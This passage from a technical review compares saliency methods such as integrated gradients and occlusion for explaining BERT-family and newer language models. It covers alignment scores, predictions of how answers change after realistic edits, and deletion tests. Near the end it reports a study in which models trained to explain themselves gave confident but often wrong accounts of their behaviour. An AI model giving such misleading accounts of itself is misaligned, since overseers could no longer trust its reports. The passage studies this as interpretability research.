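A third possible explanation involves the mask token. Suppose BERT-small names the older film whenever the question doesn't clearly ask for the newer one. Masking "earlier" would then hardly change its output, so occlusion would give the word a score near zero. That score would correctly measure the effect of the mask, but replacing "earlier" with "later" could still change the answer, so a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model never uses the word.

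If so, BERT-small's occlusion alignment should be low for "earlier", "first" and "older" and higher for "later", "younger" and "more recently". Part of the rise in occlusion alignment with model size could then come from larger models favoring a default answer less, rather than from better reasoning.

IG could still give "earlier" a high score in the same case. The L2 norm discards signs, so entries that would cancel in a signed sum still add to the score. IG and occlusion could therefore score "earlier" differently even if both calculations were correct.

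The published alignment scores combine all the comparative words. Scoring each word separately would be an easy first test because it would need no new training. If BERT-small relies too much on frequent words and IG is faithful, IG scores should be higher for those words than for the others. If the model instead has a strong default answer, occlusion scores should be low for the frequent words.

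### Which questions the percentages cover

Ray Choudhury and colleagues define the alignment score as a share of all the questions in a dataset, but their figures don't fit this definition. BERT-small has an F1 of 45.3 on edited comparison questions. The share of exactly correct answers can't be higher than F1, so at most 45.3% of the questions could meet the first condition. Yet BERT-small's IG alignment score is 86.3. The scores must be percentages of a smaller set, most likely the questions that the model answered correctly in both versions.

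Multiplying each alignment score by the F1 on edited questions gives an upper limit for the score as a share of *all* comparison questions.

| Comparison questions | IG, upper limit | Occlusion, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 33 | 66 |
| BERT-large | 32 | 61 |
| BERT-base | 77 | 63 |
| BERT-medium | 79 | 41 |
| BERT-small | 39 | 7 |

BERT-small's IG score is no longer far above RoBERTa-large's, and the steady contrast between small and large models largely disappears for IG. The rise for occlusion becomes steeper. Counting only correctly answered questions is reasonable for judging a saliency method because it keeps the model's errors out of the result, but it means the models are compared on different questions. RoBERTa-large's score covers nearly all the questions, while BERT-small's covers less than half, perhaps the easiest ones.

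For coreference, the samples are also very small. BERT-small's scores of 83.3 and 33.3 are what we would get from 5 and 2 cases out of 6. There were only 100 edited passages, and F1 limits how many of them each model could have answered correctly. If the scores come from one trained copy of each model, only these sample sizes fit the published percentages:

| Model | Possible number of coreference cases |
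|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 33 or 66 |
| BERT-large | 24 or 48 |
| BERT-base | 14 or 28 |
| BERT-medium | 11, 22 or 33 |
| BERT-small | 6, 12, 18 or 24 |

With the smallest samples, IG passes the test in 14 of 17 cases for the two smaller models and in 17 of 71 for the three larger ones. A gap this large is very unlikely to arise by chance. Occlusion passes in 6 of 17 and 43 of 71 cases, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in ten. These estimates treat the cases as independent, although different models answered some of the same questions. The fall in IG alignment on coreference is fairly secure, but the rise in occlusion alignment might be partly due to chance.

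### Problems with the expected tokens

In many comparison questions, only one token is supposed to matter. For the film question, a standard t-test would compare "earlier" with five other tokens. To pass, "earlier" would have to score about 2.3 standard deviations above the average of the other five.

Suppose "earlier" scores 0.9, "or" scores 0.8 and the other four tokens score 0.1. The question fails, even though "earlier" has the highest score, because the high score for "or" increases the spread. If "earlier" instead scores only 0.3 and the others score 0.15, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the question passes. A method can therefore have a low alignment score because it gave a high score to one other token in the question, not because it missed the comparative word.

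Neither group of tokens includes the dates. IG or occlusion could assign zero to both 1932 and 2003, and the question would still pass if "earlier" stood out. The test therefore checks whether the model uses the comparative word, which is only part of the comparison. A model that combined "earlier" with the "pre-Code" shortcut could count as aligned without comparing any dates.

The coreference edits allow a similar shortcut. In the Górecki example, a model could find the phrase about the aunt and pick the nearest name before it. It might then answer Górecki for the original passage and Wazowski for the edited one without connecting any pronoun to a name.

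The expected steps are also the researchers' own idea of how to answer, and a model can depart far from them. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT-base model on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages, and it answered 65.7% correctly. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, and in most of these its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A faithful saliency method would often give the question's words little importance in such a model.

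The edited comparison questions partly address this objection, because the model has to use the comparative word to get both versions right. But they don't establish which other words should be unimportant. For example, a model might use "or" to find the two names, since it separates them.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would use models whose important tokens are already known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created such models by inserting special tokens into the film reviews and online comments used for training and making the correct label depend on those tokens. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In another, the label depended on which of two tokens came first.

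The researchers verified that BERT had learned the shortcuts. It labelled at least 99.7% of the texts correctly when the label followed the planted rule. Models trained without the planted tokens got 50%, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. The researchers then measured precision, the share of planted tokens that a saliency method ranked at the top. They checked only the highest-scoring token when one token was planted, and the top two when two were planted.

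| Method for BERT | One token: film-review sentences | One token: full film reviews | One token: online comments | Order of two tokens: film-review sentences | Order of two tokens: full film reviews | Order of two tokens: online comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG with a mask baseline, explaining the logit | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| L2 norm of the plain gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
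| LIME with 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

IG often missed tokens that determined the answer, so it can fail in a BERT model as the first explanation requires. When Bastings and colleagues used IG to explain the probability instead of the logit, its precision on a single token in the online comments fell to 0.28, even with 1,000 steps. Increasing the number of steps generally made little difference.

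However, they used signed sums for IG instead of the L2 norm, and this choice can matter a lot. For the plain gradient, taking the mean of the entries instead of the norm reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. They did not test occlusion, question answering or BERT models of different sizes, so their results don't explain the trends that Ray Choudhury and colleagues found.

The same approach could work for comparison questions. Researchers could replace "earlier" and "later" with two invented words, "blick" and "dax", and train models of all five sizes until they answered nearly every question correctly with either word. Each model would then need the invented word to choose an answer. The questions would have to be simple enough for BERT-small to reach this accuracy. In one set of models, the two words would be equally common in training, and in another, "blick" would be several times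 as common as "dax".

| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| IG is unreliable in larger models | IG misses the invented words more often in large models, whatever their frequency |
| Small models rely too much on frequent words, and IG shows it | IG scores in small models are higher for "blick" when it is more common, and the difference disappears when the words are equally common |
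| A masked question gets a default answer | Occlusion misses "blick" more often when it is more common, but not "dax" |

More than one of these could be true. The experiment would also show whether occlusion really does better in large models, because the researchers would know that every model uses the word. They would also have to rule out shortcuts in the passages to learn whether the models compare dates.

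### Follow-up work

No published study up to late 2026 appears to have repeated this test of IG and occlusion or tested the explanations against each other. The closest follow-up, *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023), studied connections between phrases in two texts, such as "two women" in one sentence and "two men" in another that contradicts it. Three annotators marked such pairs in 7,071 examples, which gives the expected steps a broader basis than one research team's judgement.

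The study removed the marked phrases from the inputs of six BERT-family models and measured how much the probability of the predicted label fell, adjusting for the number of tokens removed. For the shortest phrases, removing the pairs that should determine the label had a larger effect than removing random pairs in every category. Pairs that all three annotators marked tended to have the largest effects. These results suggest that the models often use the same connections as people, but removing both phrases doesn't show that a model compares them, because each could matter separately. The study covered inference and fact-checking, left question answering to future work and did not compare IG with occlusion.

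In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) applied LIME, another perturbation method, to four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a later relative of BERT, on inference and classification tasks. Performance improved with size, but agreement between LIME's scores and human explanations did not. The researchers suggest that LIME may match the internal processes of larger models less well. But larger models may instead use information that people don't mark.

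The more recent *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) studies generative Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It pairs 1,204 questions with other questions about the same passage instead of reversing a comparison. The paired questions can differ in many ways, so comparing their answers doesn't isolate the effect of one word the way replacing "earlier" with "later" does.

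## Whether the scores predict answers to changed questions and passages

People who read a heat map for one input often want to know what the model would do with another input. If "1932" and "2003" score highly in the film question, a reader may expect the answer to change when the passage dates *Blind Shaft* to 1925. The reader can check this by editing the passage and running the model again.

*Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) turned this check into a test of saliency methods. The researchers computed scores on the original input only, used them to predict whether realistic edits would change the model's answer, and compared the predictions with what the model did. Unlike the alignment score, which measures whether the expected words stand out, this test measures whether the scores can be used to predict the model's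 behaviour.

### A model that always answers yes

One HotpotQA question asks whether two films are both documentaries. The passage describes each as a documentary, and the model, a version of RoBERTa trained on HotpotQA, correctly answers yes. IG gives high scores to both occurrences of "documentary" in the passage, so a reader would naturally conclude that the model checks the two genres.

Ye and colleagues replaced one or both occurrences with "romance", which makes the right answer no. The model still answered yes to all three edited versions.

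The two words may still have influenced the output, as the IG scores indicated. IG compares "documentary" with a blank baseline, whereas the edit compares it with "romance". If the model responds only to whether each place contains a word for a type of film, either word will push it towards "yes". Occlusion with a mask could mislead a reader in the same way. The edits may also have lowered the probability of "yes" without making "no" the more likely answer.

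To test this at a larger scale, Ye and colleagues collected three sets of questions.

- **Yes/no questions (50):** these ask whether two things share a property, such as whether two astronauts are both from Germany. The researchers marked the words that state the property ("French" and "German") and made all four combinations of two values. They predicted that the answer would change if the marked words had a high total score. It changed for 26 of the 50 questions.
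- **Bridge questions (50):** these require two facts. One asks for the fight song of the university whose main campus is in Lawrence, Kansas. The researchers added sentences that fit only the main part of the question, such as "Texas Fight is a fight song of the University of Texas at Austin." They predicted that the model would fall for such sentences if the main part had a large share of the whole question's score. It did for 28 of the 50.
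- **Adversarial SQuAD (276):** SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and an earlier project had added misleading sentences to some of the passages. The researchers predicted that the model would resist these sentences if the names and numbers in the question scored highly.

### Scores for pairs of words

Answering a question about a passage depends on matching words in the question to words in the passage. A single score for "1932" combines all the ways the model uses that token, including its links to the film's title, "earlier" and "2003". Ye and colleagues therefore also tested methods that score pairs of tokens.

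Their own method, layer-wise attention attribution, applies the IG calculation to attention weights instead of embeddings. An attention weight determines how much information one position takes from another, and each layer has several parallel sets of weights, called heads. Let $A_l$ be all the weights in layer $l$, and let $F_l(\alpha A_l)$ be the target score when the program multiplies only that layer's weights by $\alpha$. The scores for the layer are

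$$\text{score}(A_l) = A_l \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_l(\alpha A_l)}{\partial A_l}\, d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The score for a pair of tokens is the sum of its scores over all heads and layers.

An earlier method, attention attribution, scaled the attention weights in every layer at once. Normally, the weights in later layers depend on the results of earlier ones. Scaling them all together breaks this dependence and can distort the gradients for the earlier layers. The layer-wise version scales the weights in one layer at a time and lets the model compute the later layers as usual, so it needs a separate integral for each layer.

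### How often the predictions were right

The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method correctly predicted whether the answer would change. The "random numbers" row gives the estimated percentage for meaningless scores.

| Basis for the prediction | Yes/no | Bridge | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commoner outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Random numbers, best threshold | about 58 | about 60 | about 54 |
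| Model's confidence in its answer | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| IG | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| LIME | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| SHAP | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Archipelago (pairs) | 56.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Attention attribution (pairs) | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution (pairs) | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

Random numbers do better than guessing because Ye and colleagues chose the threshold between high and low scores using the same questions they tested on. For each method, they picked the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, which inflates any method's result when there are only 50 questions. IG's 72% is still unlikely to be luck, since random numbers would do as well only about one time in a hundred on either of the small sets.

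A second measure, the AUC, avoids the problem. It is the chance that a method correctly ranks a question whose answer changes against one whose answer stays the same, so 50% means no information. On yes/no questions, the model's confidence had an accuracy of 64% but an AUC of 49.8%. IG had AUCs of 75.2%, 77.9% and 61.1% on the three sets, and layer-wise attention attribution had 87.9%, 81.7% and 72.1%. IG scores therefore carried some information about how this model would respond to edits, though less on adversarial SQuAD.

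The layer-wise method's advantage is less certain. It was right on 42 yes/no questions, and IG was right on 36. In bootstrap tests, which repeat the comparison on resampled questions, its lead over IG was significant on yes/no questions and adversarial SQuAD but not on bridge questions.

It is also unclear whether the layer-wise method did well because it scores pairs. For the yes/no questions, Ye and colleagues added up the scores of every pair that included a property word, which leaves only a total for those words. Archipelago also scores pairs, but it did worse than IG on all three sets. It measures a pair's effect with nearly all the other words masked, which can turn a question and passage into nonsense. The layer-wise method may have done well because it leaves the text intact.

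A changed answer also doesn't establish that the model compared the two properties. Ye and colleagues counted a model as comparing them if its answer changed for at least one edited version, but a model that used information about only one of the two films could meet this condition.

Some answers may have changed merely because the text changed. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that models can react to any edit, and recommends comparing the effect of a targeted edit with the effect of edits that preserve meaning. Ye and colleagues did not include such a control. They did try reordering the paragraphs, which often changed the model's answer, and they believe current saliency methods can't reveal this kind of sensitivity to position.

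They did not test single-token occlusion. The closest methods they tested were LIME and SHAP, which change many tokens at a time. Both predicted the model's behaviour on adversarial SQuAD better than IG did.

### Using IG to find words that a model ignores

The strongest early evidence that IG reveals something real about a model's behaviour comes from *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018), published before the release of BERT. The researchers used IG to look for weaknesses in three question-answering networks, one each for images, tables and passages of text, and then wrote edits to exploit them. The baseline was an empty question with the image, table or passage left in place, so the scores covered only the question's words.

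The image network correctly answered "very" when asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". IG gave most of the words, including "symmetrical", scores near zero. The network still answered "very" when the researchers changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", and when they asked "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building".

They then found nouns with consistently low scores, such as "childhood" and "copyrights", and substituted them for the subjects of questions that the network had answered correctly. The answer stayed the same in 75.6% of cases, as the low scores had predicted.

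The researchers based a different attack on the high scores of unimportant words. The image network relied heavily on general words such as "what", "many" and "is", so they used words of this kind to write phrases that don't change a question's meaning, such as "in not a lot of words". For comparison, they also added phrases made of words with low scores. The table shows the network's accuracy for each type of phrase, counting a question as correct only if the network still answers it correctly whichever phrase of that type is added.

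| Phrases added to the question | Image questions | Table questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 33.5% |
| Made from low-scoring words, such as "tell me" or "please answer" | 46.9% | 27.1% |
| Made from high-scoring words, such as "in not a lot of words" | 19% | 3.3% |

The comparison for table questions is uneven because the researchers used four attack phrases but only two control phrases. For images, they used three of each. The attack phrases were longer on average, but length alone doesn't explain the result. "In not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, but the first reduced accuracy to 32.5% and the second to 49.8%.

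With no question at all, the image network kept 44.3% of its original accuracy, because it could often guess the answer from the image. This makes it less striking that the network kept more than half of its original accuracy when the researchers deleted every word except "color" from all the questions.

Mudrakarta and colleagues tested whether IG could predict which misleading sentences would fool the network when added to a passage. Of the 1,000 pairs of a question and an added sentence that they took, 508 fooled it. The added sentence failed to fool the network 63% of the time when it lacked a noun or adjective that scored highly in the question, and 40% of the time otherwise. For example, the sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not fool the network when it was asked who was Count of Melfi, but changing "Bracco" to "Melfi" did.

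This test lacks an important control. A sentence that leaves out one of the question's nouns resembles the question less, so it might be less misleading regardless of how IG scores that noun. To test whether the score predicts the effect, the researchers would have to compare sentences that lack a high-scoring noun with sentences that lack a low-scoring one.

The image and table attacks are better evidence, because they included control phrases to test whether words with high scores do more damage than other words. These attacks show that IG can help a researcher find real flaws, but not that IG was necessary, since occlusion might have found the same words. All three networks are also far older than today's models.

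### Why the scores can't guarantee a prediction

A success on one model does not mean that the same scores will predict another model's behaviour. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general limit that applies to IG and SHAP. A simple case illustrates it. Take two functions of one variable,

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2,$$

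with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both functions rise from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases. But at the input, $f$ has a slope of 1 and $g$ has a slope of −1. A small increase in $x$ would raise $f$ and lower $g$, and nobody could tell which from the score.

The theorem extends this to any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, and to any rule for drawing conclusions from its scores. Suppose a user wants to know whether raising one feature of the input would raise or lower the output. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest rate of correct answers over all models where the output falls, and specificity its lowest rate over all models where it rises. Then

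$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss has a rate of 0.5 for each, so no rule can guarantee better results than a coin toss. The proof requires that the set of possible models include simple functions made of straight pieces, a condition neural networks easily meet. It also requires the baseline to lie outside the range of edits under study.

Occlusion doesn't satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But it can't distinguish the two functions in the example above either, because its score is $f(1) - f(0) = g(1) - g(0) = 1$ for both.

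The limit concerns the worst case over all possible models. Training might produce only models for which the scores are informative, and IG did beat chance on RoBERTa. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on trained networks, using eight datasets of tables and images but no text. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether IG and SHAP could predict the direction or size of the effect. Both were close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tables, but no method did better on images.

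They advise defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on changed inputs. For the film question, someone who wants to know what happens when *Blind Shaft* is dated 1925 can make that edit. Saliency scores are then mainly useful for choosing which of many possible edits to try.

### How many edits it takes to change a prediction

If scores are a guide to useful edits, a better method should lead to a changed prediction with fewer edits. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, built a test on this idea for generative models. It works as follows:

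1. A saliency method ranks the tokens of a text by how much they favour the model's predicted label over the second most likely label.
2. A program masks the top 10% of tokens.
3. A separate language model, the editor, fills in the gaps so that the text fits the second label.
4. If the prediction doesn't change, the program masks another 10% and tries again, up to 50%.

The editor is meant to keep the text natural. For an instruction-tuned model on film-review sentences, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh classed at most 10.9% of the edited texts as unusual with each of the three methods they report together. When they left mask tokens in the gaps instead, they classed more than 93% as unusual.

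They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They trained one version separately for each classification task, and the other was a general instruction-tuned model. The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked across three editors. Lower is better, and a failure counts as 50%. "Erasure" is occlusion with a zero vector.

| Model and task | Erasure | IG | L1 norm of the gradient | Random tokens |
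|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-trained, film-review sentences | 35.2 | 45.1 | 33.5 | 45.0 |
| Task-trained, full film reviews | 33.3 | 43.4 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Task-trained, news topics | 42.6 | 44.8 | 44.0 | 44.7 |
| Instruction-tuned, film-review sentences | 41.1 | 44.7 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| Instruction-tuned, full film reviews | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.8 | 45.8 |
| Instruction-tuned, news topics | 43.3 | 43.2 | 44.5 | 43.1 |

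On the task-trained model, erasure clearly beat IG on both kinds of film review, and IG did no better than choosing tokens at random. The differences nearly disappeared for the instruction-tuned model, except on film-review sentences. No method consistently beat random choice for that model on news topics.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used poor settings for IG. They chose a zero baseline, near which a transformer's gradients can be extreme, and only five steps. They also rescaled the IG scores for each label before subtracting one set from the other, so the result no longer exactly explains the difference between the labels. The results are good evidence against IG with these settings, but a better baseline and more steps might improve it.

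The test also depends on the editor. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review is easy, but turning a sports story into a business story may take many coordinated changes. A token can therefore matter to the prediction even if it isn't a useful place for the editor to start. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification and left question answering to future work.

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) found in *iFlip* that the scores can matter very little when a stronger language model edits the text. They asked language models to rewrite a text until a BERT classifier changed its label, and after each failed attempt they told the model which words had scored highest. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they also tried naming random words or the lowest-scoring words instead. Averaged over four tasks, the label changed 80% of the time with random words and 75% to 79% of the time with the top words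 from four saliency methods.

These methods did not include IG or occlusion. The editors also often rewrote whole sentences instead of changing only the words they were given, so the experiment is better evidence of how useful the scores are to an editor than of how faithful they are.

### Newer models and written explanations

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* is the closest recent test on question answering. It uses GPT-5-mini to predict how a smaller model will answer the second of two questions about a SQuAD passage. GPT-5-mini predicts once when given the smaller model's answer to the first question, and again when also given an explanation of that answer. The paper measures how many percentage points the explanation adds to the share of exactly correct predictions.

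| Explanation of the first answer | Increase across three models |
|---|---|
| The highest-scoring token | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The highest-scoring sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| An explanation the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The scores come from a version of SHAP that hides parts of the passage, so they are closer to occlusion than to IG. The study left out gradient methods, partly because they have no standard implementation for generated text.

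Knowing the most important token did not help. Being told that "Arthur" mattered most to the answer "Arthur Woolf" gives little idea of how the model will answer a different question. Seeing the highest-scoring sentence raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy in predicting Llama 3's answers by 16.9 points. But GPT-5-mini did not see the passage, so the sentence also gave it some of the passage's content. A random sentence raised accuracy by 4.5 points. When DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions instead, the gain from the highest-scoring sentence fell to 3.9 points.

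The written reasoning has the same problem. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from information about the passage and the task rather than about Llama 3.

Other tests from 2026 examine models' written explanations of their own behaviour instead of saliency scores, with mixed results. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests frontier models in seven domains and reports that their explanations help predictors. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studies mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, and finds no benefit from the ordinary explanations of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-397B.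 Training the two models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) examines what happens when a user adds a suggestion to a prompt about an ethical dispute. The researchers kept the model's response fixed and trained a small network to adjust the model's internal activations so that its next-token probabilities matched those for the other version of the prompt. They used IG to score the adjustment at each position, then removed the adjustments one at a time to measure the actual effect of each.

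For each response, the researchers compared the five adjustments with the highest IG scores and five random ones. The median rank correlation between the scores and the real effects was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.68 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Using only the size of each adjustment gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53. IG can therefore add useful information in current models, but these scores were for learned adjustments halfway through the network. No experiment published by late 2026 appears to test whether IG and single-token occlusion scores for the words in a passage predict a current model's answers after realistic edits.

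## Deletion tests and what they can establish

Most comparisons of saliency methods use a deletion test, because a program can run one on any text, while editing passages by hand is slow and each edit tests only a few words. The program removes the tokens that a method scored highest and records how far the model's output falls. If the scores are accurate, the output should fall quickly.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the deletion curve

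Comprehensiveness is the drop in the target score after the program removes the highest-scoring tokens, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop after it removes everything else, and a small drop is good. Both depend on how many tokens count as high-scoring. To avoid choosing a number, a program can remove the tokens one by one and average the drop over all the steps. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, write this average for a text of $N$ tokens as

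$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ F(x) - F(x_{\setminus \{r_1, \dots, r_i\}}) \right],$$

where $r_1$ is the first token to go, $r_2$ the second, and so on. The name stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Removing tokens from the highest score down gives comprehensiveness, and removing them from the lowest score up gives sufficiency. Some papers instead report the area under the curve of the output itself, where a lower number is better.

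The earlier model has the target score $ab + 0.6c$, where $a$ and $b$ stand for the two dates and $c$ for the word "pre-Code". The output starts at 1.6. IG ranks "pre-Code" first, while occlusion ranks the dates first.

| Order of removal | Drop after one token | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG: "pre-Code", date, date | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.27 |
| Occlusion: date, date, "pre-Code" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.20 |
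| Date, "pre-Code", other date | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.40 |

IG does better on the average, although occlusion causes the larger first drop. The third order does better than both, but no sensible set of scores would produce it. The two dates have the same role in the function, so a method that ranks one of them above "pre-Code" should rank the other above it too. An order of removal can therefore score best on a deletion test without describing the model better.

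### How far the test favours occlusion

Occlusion scores each token by removing it and recording the drop in the target score. If a deletion test removes only the top-ranked token and uses the same replacement and target score, IG can at best tie with occlusion, because occlusion's top-ranked token is already the one whose removal causes the largest drop.

Huang and Chan acknowledge this in their comparison of methods for generative models. One of their methods, value zeroing, blanks out a token's content inside the network and measures the effect, so it closely resembles occlusion. They say value zeroing should in theory be the upper bound for deletion tests that measure changes in probability.

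The example above shows that the guarantee covers only the first token removed. After one date is removed, removing the other changes nothing, but occlusion scored each date with the other still present. For this function, ranking tokens by their occlusion scores gives the worst possible removal order. The more tokens a test removes, the more its result depends on the effects of removing groups of tokens, which occlusion doesn't measure.

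The choice of replacement creates a similar bias. A test that replaces tokens with the mask token favours methods that also use it, either as occlusion's replacement or as IG's baseline.

### An influential comparison that left out IG

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared gradient methods, occlusion, LIME and a sampling version of the Shapley value. They trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, which reads text through small sliding windows, on three tasks: inference between two sentences, sentiment in film reviews and sentiment in tweets.

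The deletion test masked the top 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measured the area under the curve of the model's performance, where lower is better. The table gives the results for BERT, averaged over five trained copies.

| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56 | 49 | 56 |
| Occlusion | 55 | 69 | 52 |
| LIME | 48 | 59 | 42 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 38 | 49 | 39 |
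| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 37 | 50 | 37 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 57 | 64 | 56 |

Occlusion barely beat random scores on the short texts and did far worse than random on film reviews. This is surprising because the test should favour occlusion. The mismatch in replacements may have hurt it, since occlusion used zeros and the test used masks. The reviews also average more than 800 words and repeat their verdict many times, so removing one word may hardly change the output, leaving a ranking that is mostly noise. But noise would only bring occlusion down to the level of random scores, so something else must have made it do worse than random.

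Atanasova and colleagues averaged the deletion test with four other measures, such as how well the scores predict the model's confidence. On this average, a gradient method, usually one using the L2 norm, came first or second in all nine combinations of model and task, and they concluded that the occlusion-type methods were worst overall. However, one of the five measures is agreement with words that people marked, which tests plausibility. Also, for BERT on both kinds of short text, two of the three gradient methods scored below occlusion when they took the mean of the gradient's entries, but well above it when they used the L2 norm. How a method reduces each token's gradient to one number can therefore matter as much as whether it uses gradients.

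These averages also give little support to Ray Choudhury and colleagues' stated reason for choosing occlusion, which was that this study had found it the best perturbation method for transformers. For BERT, sampled Shapley values had a higher overall average than occlusion on two of the three tasks.

The study did not include IG. The closest method it included was gradient times input, which is IG with one step from a zero baseline. This method did no better than random when each token's values were averaged into one score, which ranks tokens the same way as a signed sum, but it was among the best methods when the values were combined with the L2 norm. This suggests that the L2 norm might help IG too, but the result is only indirect evidence on whether IG would beat occlusion.

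### Random baselines and comparable scores

A drop of 0.4 after removing the top tokens means little if removing random tokens causes the same drop. Basu and Chakraborty compared attention and gradient explanations with random tokens by computing win rates, where a rate below 50% means that the explanation did worse than random tokens. When text was removed by deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations of model, English dataset and type of explanation. The plain gradient accounted for 14 of the 18, which is half of all its results.

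In one case, a model correctly labelled "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive. The gradient gave its highest scores to "a" and "movie", and those words did worse than every random set. Basu and Chakraborty call such explanations anti-faithful. That term is too strong for most of the 18, because only two had win rates below 40% and the others were close to chance.

The tests on large models did not include IG because it needs too much memory. In three of the models, win rates had almost no correlation (less than 0.04 in absolute value) with how well the explanations matched human-marked words. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against using agreement with humans to judge faithfulness.

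Edin and colleagues address a different problem, which is that a deletion score also depends on the model. They compare two linear functions of four inputs, each equal to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

The weights of a linear function are perfect importance scores, but their comprehensiveness varies with the function. It is 0.75 for $f_1$ and 0.90 for $f_2$, because $f_2$ depends mostly on one input, so its output falls faster as inputs are deleted. Interactions between inputs also affect comprehensiveness, which can range from 0.325 to 0.6 for a function built from two ORs and from 0.65 to 0.925 when ANDs replace the ORs.

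Trained models differ just as much. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues rescale each score by the lowest and highest that any order of removal could achieve for that model and text:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

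Trying every order is feasible for texts of up to about 12 tokens. For longer texts, the search builds up orders one token at a time and keeps only the most promising few at each step.

Normalizing often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it largely preserved the ranking of the saliency methods. It therefore doesn't alter comparisons of IG and occlusion on a single model, but it casts doubt on comparisons between models, such as Atanasova and colleagues' finding that explanations of the convolutional network were usually the most faithful.

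### Removing features and retraining the model

Deletion tests share occlusion's problem with out-of-distribution inputs. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) as a remedy for image classifiers. A researcher removes the highest-scoring features from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new model has learned from altered images, low accuracy should mean that the removed features carried information that the rest of the image lacked. Many popular attribution methods did no better on this test than choosing features at random.

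Cai, Ardoin and colleagues reproduced this result on three small image datasets in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026). With 90% of the features removed, IG and two other gradient methods did worse than random. They think the test is at fault, because ROAR checks whether a method found every useful feature in the data, while saliency scores concern the features that one particular model used. Suppose a model compares the dates in film questions, and a researcher removes the dates from every passage. A retrained model could learn to rely on "pre-Code" and still answer many questions correctly, even though the scores correctly showed that the original model used the dates.

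They identify negative scores as a major cause. A feature shared by two kinds of animal, for example, can lower the probability of the correct class because it is even stronger evidence for the other. Removing the highest-scoring features first leaves such features in place, and the retrained model learns to use them.

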